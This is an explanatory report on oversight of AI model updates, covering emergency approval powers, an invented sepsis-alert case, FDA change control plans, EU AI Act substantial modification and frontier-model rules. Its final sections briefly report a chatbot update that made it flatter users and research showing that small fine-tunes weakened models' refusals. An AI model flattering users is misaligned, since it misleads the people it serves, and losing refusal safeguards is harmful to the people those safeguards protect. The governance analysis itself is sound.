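People who want faster approval point out that the old model keeps doing harm while validators work. If a hospital's alarm misses septic patients, some can die during a week of review. Others reply that a crisis is the worst time to skip checks, because staff are overworked, labels are late and everyone expects strange results, so a new fault can easily be mistaken for another effect of the crisis.

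Suppose that a hospital's current model misses two more septic patients a day than a hurried replacement would, and that review takes five days. Waiting for the review then means ten missed patients. Suppose also that there is a one in five chance that the replacement has a hidden fault that causes one extra missed patient a day, and that review would find half of such faults. If nobody reviews the new model after its release and a fault goes unnoticed for 100 days, skipping the review costs on average:

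0.2 × 0.5 × 1 × 100 = 10 missed patients

The two choices are equally bad. If staff would notice the fault within ten days, skipping the review leads to only one missed patient on average. If they would take a year to notice, it leads to more than 36. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly people will notice a fault. Advocates of speed tend to have website crashes or floods of alarms in mind, while advocates of caution think of patients whose alarm never sounds.

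The hospital can do better than either choice by releasing the update at once and finishing the review within the same five days. The faults that review can find then last at most five days instead of 100, and the average number of missed patients falls from 10 to 0.5. This is the strongest case for using a model before validation is complete, but it holds only if someone completes the validation. SR 26-2 sets no deadline for doing so, which is a serious weakness.

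The example leaves out important complications. Reviewers may be more lenient with a model that doctors already use. A replacement can also be worse than the old model in obvious ways, and the old model may recover without help, as the Munich surgery model largely did. None of the operators who changed models in 2020 published an estimate of how many people were harmed by review delays, so we lack the numbers needed to settle the dispute for a real hospital.

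A hurried response to a software problem can be expensive. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers, and nobody had checked the work. The eighth still contained an old trading program, which the new orders activated. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made things worse because the old program then ran on those servers too.

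Knight's staff acted fast, but they chose a rollback that nobody had tested. Turning the system off would have been much safer. Critics of review can fairly say that Knight needed a faster way to stop trading.

### Fast powers for steps that are easy to undo

A sensible compromise is to let a few people act quickly on their own, as long as the step is easy to undo and soon expires. They could pause a model, cap how many decisions it makes, switch to a simpler method or add an overlay. Retraining takes longer to test and can change many decisions at once, so it needs more approval, and so does a new objective. A bank might divide the powers like this:

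| Step | Who can approve it | Expires after |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the model | Manager on duty | 3 days |
| Cap its use, for example to small loans | Manager on duty | 7 days |
| Switch to a tested fallback | Manager on duty and an engineer | 7 days |
| Add an overlay | Business owner and a validator | 30 days |
| Use a retrained model before full validation | Emergency board, after a paired comparison | 90 days |
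| Change the objective | Normal committee | No emergency route |

The periods are only examples, and a hospital would probably need shorter ones. The 2020 relief on bank capital also had a fixed end date.

Approving overlays faster than retraining will sometimes be a mistake, because an overlay can change more decisions than a full retraining. The bank should also limit the effect of each fast step. It could require the emergency board's approval for any change that would alter more than 2 percent of decisions, whichever method produces it. The bank would have to count the combined effect of successive overlays, because staff could otherwise avoid the limit by adding several small ones.

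A step that is easy to undo in software can still harm people permanently. For example, a patient could die while an alarm is paused. The organisation therefore has to decide in advance what will replace the model during a pause, and the manager on duty needs to know what that is. The bank can keep a list of rejected borrowers and reconsider their applications when the overlay ends.

People often stop noticing temporary measures, and automatic expiry solves this problem. The people who want to keep a model past its deadline must show that it works, so a validator with doubts doesn't have to persuade the bank to remove a model that everyone already relies on.

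But expiry, like a rollback, is dangerous if it puts an outdated model back in service. For a loan model, it would be safer to send all borderline applications to loan officers until the board decides. The system should also warn people several days before the switch and never make it at night.

Extensions can also defeat the purpose of a time limit, because a busy board may extend an approval every 90 days for years without reading anything new. The bank could require a more senior person to sign each extension, and refuse a second extension unless the validator has reported some results, such as early missed payments.

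### From a nurse's complaint to closure

This invented example shows how these powers could work in a hospital with 400 patients. The hospital built its own sepsis model, which alerts staff when a patient's estimated risk reaches 6 percent. The model normally produces about 36 alerts a day, but during an epidemic the number rises to 84.

| When | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 7 a.m. | Report that nurses can't answer all the alerts | A ward's head nurse |
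| Monday, 8 a.m. | Rule out a fault in the data feed | Data engineer on call |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Split the alerts between the wards and a review nurse for three days | Physician on call for clinical software |
| Wednesday | Extend the split to day 14 | Chief medical officer |
| Day 5 | Reject a plan to retrain on the last three weeks | Independent validator |
| Day 5 | Ask for a recalibrated version instead | The physician who owns the model |
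| Day 12 | Use the new version on two wards until day 40 | Clinical AI committee, including a nurse |
| Day 33 | Confirm that the new version is fit for use | Independent validator |
| Day 35 | Release it to all wards and end the split | Clinical AI committee |
| Day 60 | Close the incident | Patient-safety officer |

The head nurse first asks for a complete pause. The physician on call could order one but decides against it, because it would also silence the alerts for the patients most at risk. Instead, the 36 highest-scoring alerts each day go to the wards as usual, and a review nurse checks the other 48, which takes eight hours at ten minutes each. If the hospital had nobody to spare, a pause with regular checks of every patient's vital signs might be the better choice.

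On day 5 the developers want to retrain the model on the most recent patients. The validator objects that overworked staff have been ordering fewer blood cultures, so many cases of sepsis may be missing from the records.

The owner then asks two physicians to review the charts of 300 patients who set off an alert and 150 who did not. At ten minutes per chart, this takes the pair about a week. The model gave the first group an average risk of 12 percent, but only 18 of the 300, or 6 percent, had sepsis, so the model now seems to overestimate the risk about twofold. None of the other 150 had sepsis, but the true rate among such patients could be as high as 2 percent, or about six of the 316 patients without an alert on a typical day.

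The developers recalibrate the scores to match. With the alert level still at 6 percent, a patient whom the old version scored at 10 percent will no longer set off an alert. The committee has to decide whether to accept this, because the developers have no special authority to decide how many missed patients are acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms. The estimate of 6 percent is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 9 percent. The committee therefore approves the update for only two wards at first, and the review nurse keeps checking every patient who would have had an alert under the old version.

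Two wards will see few sepsis cases in four weeks, so the new version also scores all other patients in the background. By day 33 the validator has compared both versions on the same patients and reviewed the charts of those who lost an alert. If the work had not been finished by day 40, the two wards would have gone back to the old scores and the split, rather than to 84 unfiltered alerts.

The patient-safety officer, who took no part in the earlier decisions, closes the incident only after answering the remaining questions, including how many patients were treated late because their alert went to the review nurse. That figure was never published for Michigan's 2020 pause. The officer also confirms that the engineers have removed the temporary split from the software, adds the missed cases to the tests for future versions, and tells the head nurse what came of the complaint.

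## Which changes regulators let a developer make without new approval

In the hospital example, the hospital made every decision itself, but a company that sells medical software or a hiring tool may also need a regulator's authorisation, or a new formal assessment, before it releases an update. US banks have more freedom, because the guidance on their models is not enforceable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union both let developers make some changes without a new authorisation or assessment if they described those changes in advance.

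### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer of AI medical software normally needs FDA authorisation before selling it, and again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining can easily be such a change. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA authorise later changes together with the device. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

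FDA's current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), a plan consists of a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance, the source of the details below, describes the same three parts.

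The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It also states how often they will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every customer will get the same version. The FDA recommends including only a few changes, all of which the manufacturer can test. Retraining on data from new patients, with the same types of input, may qualify, and so may adding support for another brand of scanner.

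The *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will make and check each change. For each part, the last column of the table gives a problem that a regime shift could cause. That column is not from the FDA.

| Part of the protocol | What the manufacturer sets out | Possible problem in a regime shift |
|---|---|---|
| Data | How it will collect and label new cases, and keep test cases out of training | Overworked staff label cases differently |
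| Retraining | What may change in the model, and what triggers retraining, such as drift | Drift triggers retraining before enough labels exist |
| Evaluation | Measures, statistical tests and pass marks | No version can reach a pass mark set in normal times |
| Update procedure | How it will install the update, inform users and monitor results | Users have no time to learn how the new version behaves |

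The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is.

The manufacturer should test each new version against both the latest version and the original device. Suppose a plan compared each version only with the one before, and allowed the share of sick patients the device detects to fall by up to half a percentage point each time. After ten updates, that share could be 5 points lower than with the device the FDA authorised, although every update had passed. A comparison with the original would reveal the decline.

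If a version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and cannot release that version. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose a different kind of plan. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, departing from it generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek to have the device seized.

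So that users can learn about the plan, the FDA also recommends that the device's labelling mention it and that a public summary describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance needed to pass them. Few buyers of a language model get that much information about future versions.

### A monitor for intensive care

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance includes example scenarios for device types including patient-monitoring software. The example below applies the FDA's rules to software of this type, using an invented device and invented figures.

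The software reads heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen levels in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan, written before an epidemic begins, allows the manufacturer to retrain it on new intensive-care patients, with the same inputs, to reduce false alarms. A new version must detect at least 90 percent of unstable patients and raise fewer false alarms than the previous one.

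| What the manufacturer wants to do | Under the plan |
|---|---|
| Release a retrained version that catches 92 percent and raises a quarter fewer false alarms | Allowed |
| Release a retrained version that catches 86 percent | Not allowed, because it missed the pass mark |
| Add blood-test results as an input | Not allowed, because the plan doesn't list it |
| Sell the software for ordinary wards, because intensive care is full | Not allowed, because it changes the use |

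The ward is the clearest case of a change outside the plan. Planned changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA thinks they should generally also keep it within its *indications for use*, which include the patients it is meant for. The manufacturer would very probably need a new application for the ward even if it had not changed the model. The FDA says a plan can include limited new inputs, so the manufacturer could have included blood tests, but it didn't think of them in time.

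Suppose the version in service now catches only 78 percent, because the new disease makes patients unstable in a different way. The retrained version that catches 86 percent is clearly better, but the manufacturer can't release it under the plan because it falls below the pass mark. The worse model then stays in service because of a rule that protects patients in normal times.

Proving that a version meets the pass mark also takes data. If the retrained version catches 92 percent of unstable patients, the manufacturer needs about 700 of them in its test set before the usual 95 percent confidence interval lies entirely above the 90 percent pass mark. At ten such patients a day from its hospitals, collecting them takes ten weeks, and none of them can be used for training. A manufacturer could ask the FDA to allow a smaller test in emergencies, but that would raise the risk of releasing a version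 that is really below the mark.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest rules on *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan and software that sorts job applications as examples, so our bank's model would probably qualify if it were used in the EU. The *provider*, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must show through a *conformity assessment* that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

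After a *substantial modification*, the law treats the system as new, and it needs another conformity assessment. The definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law after its July 2026 amendment. A change made after the system goes on sale or into use is substantial if:

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and
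- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

Another provision explicitly allows planned changes to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. If the provider specified a change in advance and documented it, the change is not a substantial modification. CERRE adds that such changes must stay within the original risk assessment. A bank that retrains its model by hand once a year may not have a system that "continues to learn", but it can still argue that it planned the retraining.

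The Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, says that a company doing a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect. For an AI model, though, it can be hard to show which aspects those are, because fine-tuning on one task can change the model's behaviour on another.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment moved the start date for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the rules start in August 2028. If conditions changed suddenly in early 2027, a company could retrain its hiring tool without having to determine whether this is a substantial modification under the Act.

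Companies also lack official advice on which changes count as substantial modifications. *Article 96* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to develop guidelines on this. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's list of planned guidelines, which includes them. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and they do not appear to have come out by early December.

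### Three changes to a hiring tool

CERRE tests the definition on a hypothetical retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs in its shops. In one version, the retailer also starts using the tool to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the vendor's assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and take on the vendor's legal duties.

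Other changes are much less clear. Suppose the retailer regularly retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how well it works for different groups. The vendor could easily have foreseen this. But if a lockdown began two months ago and doubled the monthly number of applications, people who applied during the lockdown make up 29 percent of the training data, and many of them are waiters and cooks who have never worked in a shop. The vendor foresaw the retraining but not this effect. If the vendor's assessment includes a limit, such as "no group's error rate may rise by more than 2 points", the retailer can check whether the new version is still covered. If the assessment only mentions annual retraining, the retailer and the regulator could reasonably disagree.

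The retailer might instead *lower the cut-off* for its shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply.

| Cut-off | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 points | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 60 points | 250 | 200 | 80% |

More women get an interview than before, but their chances relative to men's have fallen. The model and its data are the same. If the vendor assessed the tool at every cut-off the settings allow, it foresaw this change. If it assessed only the default of 70, the retailer might become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the cut-off. The vendor could prevent this by restricting the cut-off to the range it has tested.

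The vendor might also *replace the language model inside the tool* with a newer one. This change is more likely to count as substantial than the other two, because a new base model can change every score for reasons the vendor can't fully explain. The vendor can state in the initial assessment that it will upgrade the model, but it can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet.

The AI Act's wording is a further difficulty because a change is substantial if it "affects" compliance, which could include changes that make a tool more accurate or fairer. Under the older test in the Blue Guide, the handbook on which the Act's concept draws, a modification counts if, among other things, the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. Retraining that reduces errors for every group might therefore be substantial on a literal reading of the Act but not under the Blue Guide. Discouraging such updates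 would be perverse, so the guidelines should clarify whether they count as substantial.

CERRE proposes general criteria and lists of changes that do and don't need new approval. It also proposes that regulators consider changes to output filters, safety thresholds and human oversight, as well as to the model itself. This wider scope is sensible, as YouTube's removal of human review in 2020 showed.

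The paper received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which could save money if fewer updates counted as substantial. CERRE says that it works independently and that its members are not responsible for the content. The hiring examples are useful regardless of this support, because readers can check them against the law. The paper's warnings about the burden on companies deserve more caution, because it gives no figures for the cost of a reassessment.

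### Can a plan cover a shift that nobody foresaw?

Both schemes make it easier to update a model if the developer planned the change in advance, but regime shifts are largely unforeseen. A plan can still cover one, because it doesn't have to name the cause of a change. In 2019, no manufacturer would have written a plan for Covid-19, but one could have planned to recalibrate its model whenever predicted and observed risks differed by more than a certain amount. That plan would have covered a pandemic as well as a new treatment.

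The FDA's recommendations could allow a developer to retrain a model without new approval when conditions change. They give drift as an example of a trigger for retraining. The FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these can go. But it wants specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It would surely reject a promise to "adapt the model to new conditions", but might accept a fixed procedure with limits.

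For the intensive-care monitor, such a procedure could have these parts:

1. *Trigger.* The share of alarms that are false rises by half for two weeks, and engineers have ruled out a fault in the data feed.
2. *Permitted change.* The manufacturer may recalibrate the scores or retrain on the same inputs, but may not add inputs or change the use.
3. *Normal pass mark.* The new version catches at least 90 percent of unstable patients.
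4. *Emergency pass mark.* If no version reaches 90 percent, the manufacturer may release one that catches at least 85 percent and at least 5 points more than the version in service. It must tell hospitals about the lower figure.
5. *Fallback.* If no version passes within three weeks, hospitals return to the simple alarms on their bedside monitors.
6. *Expiry.* A version released under the emergency pass mark stays in service for at most 90 days unless the FDA authorises it.

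With this plan, the manufacturer could release the version that catches 86 percent, because the old one catches only 78. The FDA would have agreed to the lower standard in advance, when nobody was under pressure. It might well refuse such a plan, since it must be satisfied that the device will remain safe and effective after every planned change. The manufacturer would have to argue that 86 percent is still safe enough, not just that it is better than 78.

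The manufacturer needs to plan the fallback as carefully as the pass marks. The simple alarms are a better choice than the old model only if they still work for patients with the new disease, so the manufacturer should test them on the same cases. It also has to warn hospitals that the switch will bring more false alarms.

The biggest weakness of such a plan is that a new version can pass every test in it if staff have failed to record some unstable patients. The new version can also disrupt other software, as in the hospital CERRE describes, where four systems were connected and a plan of this kind covered the update. A good plan would therefore also name someone to check for these problems and let that person stop the update procedure.

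An EU provider could include the same procedure in its initial conformity assessment. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broad to make this assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but may save a reassessment later. The FDA similarly says that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. Small companies may not be able to afford the extra work at the start, although they are also the least able to pay for a new application in a crisis.

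A manufacturer that discovers a gap in its plan during an emergency can't fill it quickly, because the FDA expects most changes to a plan to need a new application. The FDA may accept a shorter type of application where well-established methods exist to evaluate the change.

### Urgent fixes and trial releases

The main text of the FDA's 2024 guidance has no separate route for urgent safety fixes. A manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault can release a fix immediately if the fix is in the plan and passes its tests, or if it is too minor to need authorisation. For any other significant change, the manufacturer will probably need a new application first, and the FDA encourages manufacturers to contact the review team. The manufacturer must also follow the general rules on correcting faulty devices.

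The EU's AI Act defines monitoring of systems in use as a way for providers to find out whether they need to take corrective or preventive action "immediately". It also defines terms for withdrawing a system from sale and for disabling one that customers already use. But its definition of substantial modification has no exception for urgent changes, so repairing a faulty system may require a new assessment, even though the company can switch it off at once.

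Article 46 of the Act lets a national authority allow a high-risk system into service before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting people's lives and health. The permission is temporary, and medical devices have their own rules. Software that decides which emergency calls get an ambulance first might qualify in a pandemic, but a retailer's hiring tool would be much less likely to qualify.

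The AI Act may also complicate canary releases. It exempts testing before a system goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. CERRE points out that companies routinely send some users' requests to a new version, and that it is unclear how the exemption applies. The Act allows real-world tests of high-risk systems under certain conditions. If a retrained hiring tool is a substantial modification, trying it on one applicant in twenty could require the developer either to meet those conditions or to complete an assessment first. Until the guidelines come out, a shadow deployment is legally safer, because it doesn't affect any applicant.

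### Updates to frontier models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have different duties under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law applies to *frontier models*, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, by the day of its release. The largest developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also publish how they decide that a modification is substantial enough to need a report.

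SB 53 therefore lets each large developer decide which updates require a report, as long as it publishes its threshold. A developer doesn't need permission and could release an emergency update the same night if the report was ready. But the law focuses on catastrophes, so it leaves out many other problems. An update that made a chatbot flatter its users, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, could easily fall below a developer's threshold, while one that made a model stop refusing dangerous questions about biology should exceed it.

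The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is more demanding than SB 53. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most advanced models. They agree to update the report if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have changed what it can do. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish reassessing the model before release. This is slower than SB 53's process in an emergency, but more likely to reveal that a change has removed a safeguard. The duty to update the report can also arise when outside conditions change, even if the model stays the same.

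On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's own rules for these models, and three weeks later it sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

PYMNTS reported that the Commission does not think every customer who modifies a general-purpose model should become its provider. As a guide, the customer becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, which is 10²⁵ operations for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is less than a millionth of the threshold, yet Qi, Zeng and colleagues weakened models' refusals by fine-tuning them on a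 small set of everyday instructions.

The amount of computing used to change a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether a safeguard still works after the change. The rules for high-risk systems depend on what the system is used for. A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model and uses it to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little computing it used.
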